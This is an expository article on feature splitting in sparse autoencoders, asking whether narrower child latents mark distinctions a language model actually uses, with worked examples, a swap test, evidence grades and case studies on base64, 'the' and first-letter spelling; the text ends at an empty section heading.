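# Whether Finely Split Features Are Used in a Network's Downstream Computation

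## Feature splitting and what it means for a network to use a distinction

To describe the inside of an artificial neural network, researchers often train a second, simpler model, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to break the network's internal activity into a list of parts that people can interpret. When they allow a longer list, a part that looked whole in the shorter one tends to split into several narrower parts, which is called feature splitting. For example, a small SAE may have one unit for full stops, while a larger one has separate units for full stops in different kinds of text. People can often make sense of the narrower units by looking at the examples that activate them, but this doesn't show that the network uses the finer distinction, and researchers disagree about how often it does. This disagreement bears on a larger one about whether a network has a definite, finite set of features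 or whether the level of detail is up to the person describing it.

### Activations, latents and dictionary size

A language model converts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At any given layer, the model's state at each token is a vector of numbers, the activation vector. Inspecting these numbers one at a time is often unhelpful, because many of them respond to a mixture of things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a single neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, and each feature has its own direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. A feature here means a property of the input that the network represents. If superposition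 is right, an activation vector x is approximately a weighted sum of a few such directions:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f(x) is the strength with which that direction is present.

An SAE learns a decomposition of this form from examples. Its encoder computes each strength by taking a weighted sum of the entries of x, adding a bias and replacing negative results with zero. Its decoder adds up the directions in those amounts to give a reconstruction x̂. Training lowers a loss that Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, write in its general form as

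loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, most simply through the L1 norm (the sum of the strengths), and λ sets the penalty's weight. TopK versions instead allow only a fixed number of nonzero strengths per input. The number of nonzero strengths on an input is its L0.

A latent is one unit of the learned dictionary, made up of its encoder weights and decoder direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "feature" for the property that a latent may capture. This matters here because the dispute is about whether extra latents bring extra features.

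Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, varying the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072 latents. As the dictionary grew, single latents split into clusters of narrower ones. For example, one latent for base64-encoded strings became three in the dictionary of 4,096 latents and many more in the dictionary of 16,384. Here, the broad latent is called the parent, the narrower ones its children, and two children of the same parent siblings. These relationships don't always form a tree, because latents can also merge as the dictionary grows.

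The loss does not depend on what later layers do with the activations, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, downstream effects can serve as an independent check on the latents. The most direct check is ablation, in which the experimenter sets one latent's activation to zero, runs the rest of the network, and records what changes. If F is the rest of the network and the latent contributes hd to the activation vector a, the effect is F(a − hd) − F(a). Attribution estimates such an effect without a second run by multiplying the latent's activation by how much a chosen output changes per unit of that activation. A transcoder is a different kind of dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, so its latents describe the layer's computation.

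### Three accounts of splitting

Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic conjectured that there is an idealised set of features which dictionary learning would return if the dictionary had no size limit. These features would lie in tight clusters, because features with similar effects on the output tend to have similar directions. For example, any feature that is active on full stops should raise the probability of a space and a capital letter, whatever the surrounding text. A small dictionary has no room for every member of a cluster, so it learns one less specific latent that covers roughly the same cases, and the result is a "summary" of the full set. On this account a larger dictionary describes the true set more accurately, and because that set is finite, splitting ought to stop once the dictionary has reached it.

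Demian Till argued for something close to the reverse, and Stefan Heimersheim found his arguments compelling. On this view, the true features are atomic, and a child latent combines several of them, such as "full stop" and "legal text". The sparsity penalty produces these composites because it is smaller when one latent is active than when two are. This is also a realist position, since it assumes a finite set of true features, but it implies that larger dictionaries move further from that set. It also predicts that if a composite latent is active wherever "deception" and "exam" occur together, the plain "deception" latent may be inactive there, so anyone who relies on it as a detector will miss those cases. This failure is a form of absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) documents.

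On a third account, there is no finite list of features to find. Temperature, age and colour vary continuously, and a network may represent each along a curve or surface in activation space, called a feature manifold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an SAE can handle a manifold. A small fixed group of latents can span the whole space that contains it, with their joint strengths giving the position on it. Or many latents can tile the manifold, each active over a limited stretch. Tiling becomes possible when the dictionary has more latents available for a manifold than the manifold's space has dimensions, because it can then use different groups of latents in different places. A larger dictionary can have smaller tiles, so on this account the manifold would be real but the number of tiles would depend on the dictionary.

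These positions partly overlap. Bricken and colleagues conceded that their L1 penalty may push the dictionary too far towards sparsity. They also remarked that some manifolds cannot be uniquely described by a finite number of one-dimensional features, in which case the search for the correct number may be ill-posed. A dense enough cluster of nearly identical discrete features is also hard to tell from a continuum.

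We cannot distinguish the three explanations by the geometry of the dictionary, because siblings have similar decoder directions under all of them. On the Anthropic conjecture, this is because their effects are similar; on Till's view, because they contain the same atom; and on the manifold view, because they are neighbouring pieces of one curve. Evidence that could distinguish the explanations has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious place to look is the rest of the network.

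### How a sparsity penalty can split features by itself

Suppose activations contain only two features, A and B, whose directions v_A and v_B are perpendicular unit vectors. Three kinds of input occur equally often: A only, B only, and both. A dictionary with two atomic latents reconstructs all three exactly. One latent is active on two thirds of the inputs and both are active on the remaining third, so the mean L0 is 4/3.

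We can now add a third latent with the direction v_A + v_B. One layer of encoder weights can make the three latents mutually exclusive. The first computes x·(v_A − v_B), which is 1 when only A is present and zero or less otherwise. The second computes x·(v_B − v_A). The third computes x·(v_A + v_B) − 1, which is 1 when both features are present and 0 when only one is. Reconstruction is still exact, and the mean L0 is now 1. Once the composite direction is rescaled to length one, the L1 penalty also falls, from 4/3 to about 1.14, because the diagonal of a unit square is shorter than two of its sides.

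Jin and colleagues prove a more general result for a broad feature and a perpendicular component that accompanies it on some inputs. If their strengths are z₁ and z₂, two separate latents incur an L1 penalty of z₁ + z₂, while a single latent pointing along their sum incurs √(z₁² + z₂²), which is always less. Under TopK, the merged latent uses one slot instead of two. The comparison assumes that both options reconstruct the input equally well, which a single fixed direction can do only if the two components occur in a constant ratio. Where the ratio varies, a dictionary with spare capacity can add latents for other ratios, which is one way splitting can continue well past the first merged latent.

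Till's argument also applies to dictionaries too small to represent every feature. Suppose a third feature C is perpendicular to the others and also has strength one, and the dictionary has room for only three latents. Including C removes a squared error of 1 on the inputs that contain it but adds a penalty of λ. Including the composite reduces the penalty by (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.59λ, on the inputs that contain both A and B. The composite therefore lowers the loss more than C does when 0.59λ times the frequency of "A and B" exceeds (1 − λ) times the frequency of C. With λ at 0.1, C must be at least about fifteen times rarer than the combination. This condition is not hard to meet in a corpus where common words turn up in every topic and many concepts are rare.

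It is also unclear where splitting would end if the loss alone determined it. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, point out that the sparsest possible dictionary has a separate latent for every activation in the dataset, with an L0 of exactly 1. The loss does not rule out this solution, although the encoder's simple form and the finite training data hinder it. This is awkward for a conjecture that the true features are whatever an unlimited dictionary would return.

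Their remedy is to choose the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits. If a latent is simply on or off and is on with probability p, reporting its state takes on average H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits per input. Two atomic latents therefore need H(p_A) + H(p_B) bits, and three mutually exclusive ones need the sum of their entropies. In the example above, the atomic dictionary needs 2H(2/3), about 1.84 bits, and the split dictionary needs 3H(1/3), about 2.75. The atomic dictionary is therefore better by this criterion, even though splitting lowers L0. Adding a composite latent shortens the description only when A and B are strongly correlated. If each occurs on 10 per cent of inputs and they occur together on 9 per cent, the split dictionary needs about 0.60 bits and the atomic dictionary about 0.94.

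This criterion gives a principled way to limit splitting, and its results are sensible in at least one simple case. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared SAEs with the same reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Very sparse SAEs had latents resembling whole digits, dense ones had latents resembling small fragments, and the SAE with the shortest description had latents resembling strokes. This comparison involved no downstream computation, and the criterion does not require any. An investigator can set the tolerated error by the change in a network's output, but when two dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly, as both do in the example of A and B, only the frequencies of A and B decide between them. The criterion therefore gives the same result whether a network computes something special from the conjunction or ignores it.

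Reconstruction can produce hundreds of latents for variation that the network ignores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a result by Braun and colleagues on the direction with the highest variance at one site in a language model. After the first token position, the direction was functionally inert, meaning that replacing its value with the value from another input did not change the output. An ordinary SAE still assigned 593 latents to it, while a variant trained to take the network's output into account assigned two. An inert direction is an extreme case, however, and most splits concern directions that have some effect.

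The sparsity argument establishes that splitting would happen even if the network did not use the narrower latents. It does not establish whether the network uses them. A later neuron may well respond to A and B together and to neither alone. The composite latent would then mark a distinction the network uses, whatever the reason it is in the dictionary.

### The shared part, the residual part and the swap test

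The direction of a child latent has a part it shares with its siblings and a residual part of its own. For full stops, the shared part might encode that a capitalised word comes next, and the residual part might encode something about which capitalised words are likely. The claim that the network uses the child could refer to either part, and an experiment can easily confuse the two.

Let v, r₁ and r₂ be perpendicular directions of length one. Two siblings have the directions

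u₁ = v + 0.5r₁ and u₂ = v + 0.5r₂,

and on any input at most one of them is active, with strength 1. Somewhere downstream a component takes a weighted sum of the activation vector, with weights w. Call it a reader.

A reader with w = v receives 1 from either child. Ablating whichever child is active removes this entire input, but replacing u₁ with u₂ leaves it unchanged. Because both children affect the reader in the same way, it would work identically with a single parent latent in the direction v.

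A reader with w = v + r₁ receives 1.5 from u₁ and 1 from u₂. Ablating either child removes its whole contribution, while replacing u₁ with u₂ lowers the reader's input by 0.5, which is the effect of the distinction between them. The swap test replaces one child's contribution with a sibling's or the parent's and changes nothing else. Ablation has large effects on both readers, so only the swap test shows that the distinction reaches one reader and not the other.

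| Reader | Ablate u₁ | Ablate u₂ | Swap u₁ for u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = v | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| w = v + r₁ | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| w = v + r₁ + r₂ | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The reader in the last row has weight on both residual parts. An experimenter who examined its weights one child at a time would correctly conclude that it responds to what is peculiar to each, but could miss that it responds equally to both and so does not distinguish them. Whether a reader distinguishes the siblings depends on the difference w·(u₁ − u₂), here w·(0.5r₁ − 0.5r₂), in which the shared part cancels. Defining the shared part as the average of the two children instead of v would change the residual parts but not this difference.

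Attribution has the same limitation as ablation. For a linear reader, the two give the same number with opposite signs, so each child feature can have an attribution of 1 even if the reader responds identically to all of them.

Similarity scores between whole latents can be misleading about whether the latents differ in function. Suvorikova and colleagues show that two latents with perpendicular decoder directions can have exactly the same effect on the output, so different directions don't prove different functions. They also define causal similarity, which measures how closely the effects of ablating each latent agree, averaged over inputs. When the rest of the network is linear, this score is the product of how much the latents are active on the same inputs and how closely their directions agree after the network has transformed them. Siblings that are never active together therefore have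 a causal similarity of zero, even if ablating either one has the same effect, and a reader could easily mistake this for evidence of separate roles. The swap test avoids the problem because it compares the two siblings on the same input.

### Four grades of evidence

Experiments on split latents differ in how much they can establish, and it is useful to have a fixed scale for them:

1. Ablating the child changes a later activation or the output.
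2. Swapping the child for a sibling, or for the parent, changes it.
3. The change under the swap is larger than the change from a random direction of the same length, and its content fits the distinction that the latents seem to mark.
4. An identified component, such as a neuron or an attention head (a part of the network that moves information between tokens), reads the difference between the siblings, and its response accounts for the change.

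Grade 3 needs the random-direction control because almost any change to an activation vector changes the output a little. In the example, the difference between the siblings has length 0.71. A random vector of that length in a space of 1,000 dimensions would typically change the value of the reader v + r₁ by about 0.03, so a swap effect of 0.5 is much larger than the control's effect. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a fairer control would draw random directions that vary in the same way.

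Experiments on whole dictionaries give some reason for this caution. Shi and colleagues report work by Korznikov and colleagues, who froze or constrained SAE directions at or near their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. These dictionaries scored 0.87 on a standard automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 on a test of causal editing, compared with 0.72. Other tests do separate the two kinds of dictionary, including one that measures control over a known circuit, so the result does not discredit causal tests in general. But it does mean that finding a sensible-looking latent with some causal effect is weak evidence that the network uses its direction.

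The size of a residual part is a poor guide to whether the network uses it. The 593 latents mentioned above covered a great deal of variance but no function. Conversely, Shi and colleagues cite a report by Gurnee and colleagues on a component that held a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of the vectors for various concepts. In a task about naming members of a category, swapping that component for another concept's put the other concept among the top five outputs on 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on 5 per cent. These swaps were between concepts, not sibling latents, and the report is self-published, with no replication that Shi and colleagues could find. Still, it shows that small size is not enough reason to dismiss a residual part.

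Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale. The levels are, in order: the feature is statistically present in the activations, it is readable, its direction is identified, a reconstruction can stand in for the original, a claimed pathway uses the feature causally, and an account of the feature predicts what happens in new interventions. This scale grades claims about one feature, while the four grades above concern the difference between two latents. A parent can therefore reach the level of causal use without any evidence that the network distinguishes its children.

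Even a strong swap result does not fully decide between the Anthropic conjecture and Till's. Suppose that one child feature is "full stop in legal text", its sibling is "full stop in a recipe", and both are composites in Till's sense. Swapping them exchanges "legal text" for "recipe". A network that uses those two context features will respond in a way that fits the distinction, even though it has no feature specific to full stops in legal text. Testing whether the effects add up can separate the accounts. If exchanging the two contexts on other tokens produces the same shift, the atoms are enough to explain it. If part of the shift appears only on full stops, the combination has an effect of its own.

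### Where the linear example breaks down

In real networks, the downstream components that read an activation vector are seldom linear. A neuron that takes x·(v_A + v_B), subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero outputs 0.5 when both features are present and zero when only one is. The conjunction is therefore a variable in the next layer, even though the activation vector was only a sum of two atoms. On an input with A alone, the attribution for this neuron is zero because a small change to A or B leaves it below its threshold. Adding B in full would still switch it on. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the first-order estimate of an ablation's effect is exact when the downstream map is linear up to a constant. Otherwise, its accuracy depends on the step being small, and removing a strongly active latent is often a large step.

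Interventions can also take the network outside its normal range. When an experimenter swaps "full stop in legal text" for its sibling from recipes, every other active latent still indicates a legal document, and that combination may never have occurred in training. Part of the network's response could then be a reaction to an abnormal input. The manifold account strengthens this worry, because if siblings are tiles on a curve, changing the strength of one can push the activation off the curve instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues use this to explain why steering a model through single latents is so often brittle. Experimenters can reduce the problem, but not remove it, by using the sibling at a strength it normally has, in a context where it might plausibly have occurred.

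A swap experiment can also miss a distinction that the network uses. The swap may have no effect because the rest of the activation vector, including whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct, carries the same distinction in another form, or because the experimenter measured the wrong output. In the example, a swap does not reduce the output of reader v, but it reduces the output of its neighbour v + r₁ by half a unit. A null result is therefore evidence against the use of a distinction only for the readers and inputs that the experiment covered.

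## Base64 strings and the word "the" in a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues first argued that a network uses the distinctions between split latents. Their transformer has only one layer, so the path from a latent to the model's predictions is short enough to calculate. An attention block feeds into a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately and contains the 512 neurons whose activations the dictionaries decompose. A matrix compresses these activations into 128 numbers, which the model adds to the contributions of the attention block and the token itself. Layer normalisation rescales the total, and a final matrix turns the result into a logit, or score, for every possible next token. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

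Apart from the rescaling and the softmax, everything after the neurons is linear. If d is a latent's decoder direction, its effects on the logits are approximately

v = d · W_down · N · W_out

where W_down is the compressing matrix, N is a linear approximation to the rescaling, and W_out is the final matrix. The entries of v are the latent's logit weights. A latent with activation h changes the logit of token t by about h·v(t). Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the authors shift each latent's weights to give them a median of zero.

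In this model, replacing one child latent with a sibling at the same strength changes each logit in proportion to the difference between the two latents' weights for that logit, so anyone with both sets of weights can predict the result of a swap test without running it.

### How the latents split

Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The single base64 latent in the dictionary of 512 is active on all the tokens of such strings, and its three children in the dictionary of 4,096 together cover the same tokens. One child is active mostly on letters and another on digits. The third at first seemed to follow no rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Decoding the strings that activated each latent most showed that the examples for the third contained stretches of ordinary ASCII text, while those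 for the other two contained none.

The letter and digit latents raise the scores of largely the same tokens, except that the digit latent has much lower logit weights for digits. This is because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, merges common sequences of characters. If "8" and "9" were adjacent, the tokenizer would have produced the single token "89", so a digit that forms a token alone cannot have another digit after it. Even in a random string, knowing that the current token is a lone digit helps to predict the next token.

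This is the most convincing split in the study. The siblings' logit weights differ on the tokens for which the distinction matters, and few people would have thought to look for this difference. The evidence for the ASCII latent is weaker, because the authors identified it by the strings that activate it and describe no corresponding difference in its predictions. Its activations suggest that the neurons carry information about what kind of data a string encodes, but we can't conclude from them that the output weights use that information.

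The latents for the word "the" split by subject. The authors matched latents across dictionaries by how similar their activations were, and compared the words that each latent promotes:

| Context in which the latent is active | Latents in the dictionary | Words it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| "the" in mathematical prose | 512 | denominator, remainder, theorem |
| "the" in machine learning | 16,384 | dataset, classifier |
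| Abstract algebra and topology | 16,384 | quotient, subgroup |
| Gravitation and field theory | 16,384 | gauge, Lagrangian, spacetime |

The broad latent is most active on "the", but also on words like "special" and "this", which noun phrases can follow. So the dictionary has grouped these words by what comes next and not just by spelling, which fits the idea that latents reflect what the model does with its input. One of the larger dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the".

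The smallest dictionary has latents that are active on every instance of one token. The parent of the P family, for example, is active on every " P", including the one at the start of " Pattern" when the tokenizer splits that word in two. It is odd that the model uses neurons for this, because it could adjust its predictions after a given token through the direct path from input to output, which bypasses the MLP. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has many features for P in different contexts, which a small dictionary cannot separate. In larger dictionaries, they did find several P latents with different contexts and logit weights.

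### The argument from downstream effects

The authors' main argument that such latents belong to the model, and not just to the text it was trained on, has four premises:

1. Training the dictionary uses only the neurons' activations, not the later matrices or the model's predictions.
2. A latent's effect on the predictions depends on those later matrices.
3. The latents' effects are interpretable and fit the inputs that activate them.
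4. If the latents reflected only regularities in the text, there would be no reason for their effects to fit in this way.

They conclude that the latents contribute to what the MLP does for the model. To support the third premise, they inspected logit weights, ablated latents, and "pinned" latents, holding them at a high value while the model generated text. For example, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and pinned a latent for Arabic script at its maximum observed value. The model then generated text that matched their interpretation of the latent.

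They also tested the logit weights of the 4,096-latent dictionary on a larger scale. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and then judged which of 100 tokens the latent would promote. Half were random tokens, and half ranked just below the top of the latent's list. Median accuracy was 74 per cent for latents and 53 per cent for individual neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

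The first two premises are true by construction and the evidence for the third is good, so the argument establishes that many latents have sensible effects. But it considers latents one at a time. The three base64 children promote mostly the same tokens, so the one-word explanation "base64" could get a high score for all of them. The argument therefore doesn't show that the model uses the differences between them.

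That step is harder than it looks, because siblings with different decoder directions will nearly always have somewhat different logit weights. The compressing matrix takes 512 dimensions to 128, so there are at least 384 independent directions in which changing the neurons' activations doesn't affect the predictions. A difference between siblings would have no effect if it lay entirely within those directions, but a random difference almost never would. If the matrix acted as a simple projection, a random difference would typically keep about half its length. Different logit weights are therefore not enough without the random-direction control that grade 3 requires, and the paper includes no such control for siblings.

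Even a sensible difference might not come from separate features, because training adjusted the neurons' activations and the later matrices together. Suppose we average the activation vectors for "the" over many machine-learning documents and subtract the average over algebra documents. The resulting direction's logit weights should favour "dataset" over "subgroup", simply because the model's predictions differ between the two sets of documents. The same holds whenever the MLP contributes differently to the predictions on two groups of inputs. A dictionary that divided the inputs only to reduce its sparsity penalty would therefore also produce children with fitting vocabularies, which weakens the fourth premise.

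Bricken and colleagues recognised this problem when they discussed whether latents such as "the in physics" are real. A model could represent "the" and "physics" as two features and add their effects, or it could have a separate feature for the combination. They expected models to have such separate features to some extent, because these allow sharper predictions. For instance, suppose that "the" raises the logits of nouns by 3 and a physics context raises those of physics words by 2. Adding the two raises "Lagrangian" by 5, but also raises the verb "radiates" by 2, even though verbs rarely follow "the". A separate feature could raise "Lagrangian" by 5 without raising "radiates".

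This is a good reason for a model to have such features, but it isn't evidence that this model has them. "Gauge", "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" would be near the top of the list on either account. The study does not report whether the narrow latent's logit weights differ from the sum of the effects of "the" and "physics", a comparison that would distinguish the two accounts. The same question applies to the digit latent. The tokenizer presumably merges digits in other text too, so a feature for base64 and a feature for lone digits might together produce everything that distinguishes the digit latent from the letter latent.

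Larger dictionaries preserve more of the model's function. Replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction from 4,096 latents keeps 79 per cent of the MLP's contribution to the model's performance, and 131,072 latents keep 94.5 per cent. Some of the extra latents must therefore carry information that affects the predictions. These may not be the latents that split an existing one, because a larger dictionary also has room for rare features that a smaller one missed.

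### Interference in the logit weights

A latent's logit weights also include many values that serve no purpose. Bricken and colleagues found this by training a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed and looking for matching latents. One pair is active on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". The two latents' activations have a correlation of 0.98, yet their logit weights are negatively correlated. Both strongly promote the full stop that follows "pone", but their weights for all other tokens are small and bear no useful relation to each other. Bricken and colleagues suggest that these small weights may not matter to the model's output, because other parts of the model already make those tokens very unlikely.

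This pair is the extreme case, but the paper reports that such disagreement is widespread. The Arabic latents in the two models have an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. If the logit weights of two latents that do the same job can differ this much, most of the difference between two siblings' logit weights might also be noise.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains where the noise comes from. Features are in superposition among the neurons and then, more densely, in the 128 numbers that follow. Their directions overlap, so a connection that the model needs for one feature produces small unwanted connections for others. The note reproduces this pattern in a toy model that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions. The useful weights are positive in both of two training runs, while the interference weights in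 one run are independent of those in the other. The note presents these results as preliminary. It also points out that useful and interference weights overlap in size for the 2023 base64 latent, so ignoring small weights would not solve the problem.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a latent in a later one-layer model for word endings in European languages, especially French. Its largest logit weights point to Arabic tokens. These weights have little effect on the model's predictions, and what effect they have is harmful. By contrast, the largest weights of a latent for Chinese point to pieces of Chinese characters and are helpful. Inferring a latent's function from its largest logit weights will therefore often give the right answer but sometimes a badly wrong one.

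To compare latents by the effects that matter, Bricken and colleagues used what they call an attribution vector. At each token in a sample of text, they multiply the latent's activation by its logit weight for the token that actually comes next:

attribution at position j = h(j) · v(token at position j + 1)

The calculation excludes tokens that never follow "pone", which removes most of the noise. Latents with similar activations across the two models also tended to have similar attribution vectors, which suggests that they help predict the same tokens.

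The attribution vector works well for matching latents between models but poorly for comparing siblings. Like causal similarity, it makes siblings look unrelated merely because they are active at different positions. It also fails to capture what is distinctive about the digit latent. A lone digit is never followed by another digit, so the latent's weights for digits never enter its attribution vector. Those weights help through the softmax, which the attribution vector leaves out, by leaving more probability for other tokens.

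Turner and colleagues use a measure that does take this into account. They define a weight's helpfulness as the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight. We can apply the same calculation to a swap. Suppose that putting the letter latent in place of the digit latent raises the logit of every digit by 3, and that the digits previously had a total probability of p. Since the next token is not a digit, the loss rises by

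log(1 − p + p·e³)

If p is 1 per cent, the swap raises the digits' probability to about 17 per cent and the loss by 0.17 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). If p is only 0.01 per cent, because the direct path from the current token has already suppressed digits, their probability rises to 0.2 per cent and the loss by 0.002 nats. The difference between the siblings' logit weights is the same in both cases but matters only in the first, and the logit weights in the 2023 study are not enough to determine which case applies.

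### The random-weights control

Text has a lot of structure, and some of it appears in a network's activations regardless of what the network has learned. To estimate how much of the latents' interpretability comes from the text, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the resulting latents responded to single tokens, such as "span" or "nature". Others, which the researchers struggled to interpret, were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of broad contexts such as computer code. They concluded that training had given the model's activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone.

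Their automated scores for how well an explanation predicts a latent's activations were less clear. The median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one, because latents for single tokens are easy to explain and the shuffled model had more of them. Among the other latents, those from the trained model scored higher. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) write that the 2023 scores effectively distinguished the two models, but this is true only if single-token latents are excluded. They tested models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In many settings, especially in the larger models, latents from randomised networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The randomised networks' latents again tended to respond to one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained networks'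 latents, did not become more abstract in later layers.

These results affect the families of split latents differently. The difference between a letter and a digit is a property of the current token, so a random network could preserve it. Finding separate letter and digit latents is therefore weak evidence about what the model learned, and the evidence for this split has to come from the logit weights. Recognising that a string encodes ASCII text usually requires several tokens, so that split is harder to attribute to a random network, although some tokens, such as "ICAgICAg", are enough on their own. The control also weakens the argument from the P latents. Single-token latents are abundant in the shuffled model, where they serve no purpose, so finding one in a small dictionary is not evidence that the model has many finer features for that token.

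In the shuffled-model control, Claude's accuracy in judging which tokens a latent would promote fell to chance. This was inevitable because shuffling also scrambled the matrices that produce the logits. The result confirms that sensible logit weights depend on trained weights, but it provides no baseline for differences between siblings within a trained model.

The control also does not rule out splitting caused by the dictionary's training objective. A sparsity penalty might divide the trained model's rich activations too finely, but the shuffled model lacks such activations, and the authors did not compare how families of latents split in the two models as the dictionary grew. Over-splitting can occur even with simple data. In a toy model in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), the data have only two components, yet a dictionary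 with extra latents achieves a lower loss than the ideal dictionary of two, even with unlimited data.

The base64 latents show one sign of such an effect. Their decoder directions are similar, but Bricken and colleagues report that their encoder weights point further apart, which helps keep the latents from activating on each other's inputs. The encoder therefore creates at least part of the sharp boundary between these latents, and the model's own activations may vary more gradually.

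### What the output layer can and cannot test

The study includes ablations, which provide grade 1 evidence, but no swap test. Still, because the path to the logits is nearly linear, we can be fairly confident that swapping the digit and letter latents would change the logits of digits, which fits the distinction between the two latents. This split would reach grade 3 if the swap were measured to change the probabilities more than a random direction of the same length does. The evidence from the "the" latents is less conclusive because their vocabularies would differ even if the model merely added a subject to an article. For the ASCII latent, the study gives no specific reason to go beyond grade 1.

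These predictions rely on linearity, which also limits their scope. In a one-layer model, only the output layer receives the MLP's output, so using a distinction just means changing the next token's probability. There are no later neurons that could respond identically to two siblings, or respond only when the difference between them exceeds a threshold. In a deeper model, later neurons might respond identically to all base64 tokens, losing the difference between letters and digits, or they might combine that difference with other information to produce an effect that the latent's direct logit weights do not show. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the linear path may make their results less likely to generalise to models with more layers.

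## Spelling tasks, where child latents carry the parent's effect

Logit weights miss a latent's effects through later layers, so researchers studying deeper models have to run the rest of the network to measure its whole effect. It helps to use a task with known answers, and David Chanin and colleagues chose spelling. Their paper *A is for Absorption* (NeurIPS 2025 oral) describes a narrow latent whose ablation greatly changes the model's answer, and traces the change to a direction that this latent shares with a broader one.

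### The first-letter task

A language model receives each token as an index into its vocabulary, not as a string of letters, so it has to learn that "dog" begins with D. Chanin and colleagues wrote prompts that gave a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". Each word was a single token. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, an open 26-layer model from Google, which did well on this task for tokens of every length.

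The dictionaries came mainly from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, in versions with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. These SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, the vector at each token that every layer adds its output to. The authors also trained SAEs on two smaller models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The authors took activations at the word's position, so the model still had to move information about the letter from there to the end of the prompt.

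To find where the activations encoded each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a classifier based on a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. They trained one probe per letter on 80 per cent of the words and tested it on the rest. The "starts with S" probe labels each word as starting with S or not, and its weights estimate the direction that encodes the letter. A probe alone shows that the letter can be read from the activations, but it doesn't show whether the model uses it.

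For each letter, the authors then picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. Usually one or two latents stood out, but in every SAE the chosen latents classified words worse on average than the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, a letter's latent had high precision (it was seldom active on the wrong words) but low recall (it was inactive on many of the right ones). In SAEs with a high L0, the reverse was true. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was best at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best L0 differed between letters.

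### Ablating the latent for "short"

Absorption explains part of the low recall. In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, is active instead.

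To measure what each latent contributes to the answer, Chanin and colleagues inserted the SAE into the model and added back its reconstruction error, so that the insertion did not change the output. They scored the output by

m = (logit of the correct letter) − (mean logit of the other 25 letters)

and recorded how much m changed when they ablated each latent at the word's token. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while the effects of all other latents were well below 0.5. A fall of 6 in m makes the correct letter about 400 times less likely relative to the (geometric) average of the others.

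This evidence that the model uses the "short" latent may be weaker than it looks, because the latent supplies about as much "starts with S" on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words. A latent's contribution along the "starts with S" probe direction is its activation times the cosine similarity between its decoder direction and the probe. The "short" latent's similarity is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation is about five times as high.

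Ablating latent 1085's contribution with the probe direction removed had almost no effect on the answer. The component along the probe direction therefore carried nearly all of the latent's effect, although a similarity of 0.12 means it accounts for only about 1.4 per cent of the latent direction's squared length.

The probe direction here is the shared part of the child latent, and everything specific to "short" is the residual part. The first ablation removed both parts and had a large effect, whereas the second removed only the residual part and had almost none. This is the case where the reader receives the same input from every child, which implies that replacing latent 1085 with latent 6510, at 6510's normal strength on S words, would leave the model's answer unchanged.

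The swap experiment was between letters. It set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words beginning with that letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, this often made the model give the new letter, so later layers do use the difference between one letter's direction and another's. Results varied widely around the averages, with some words changing completely and others not at all. Absorption would produce this pattern, though it may not be the only cause. On a word like "short", the letter's own latent is already at zero, so the edit leaves the old letter in place.

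### How often absorption occurs

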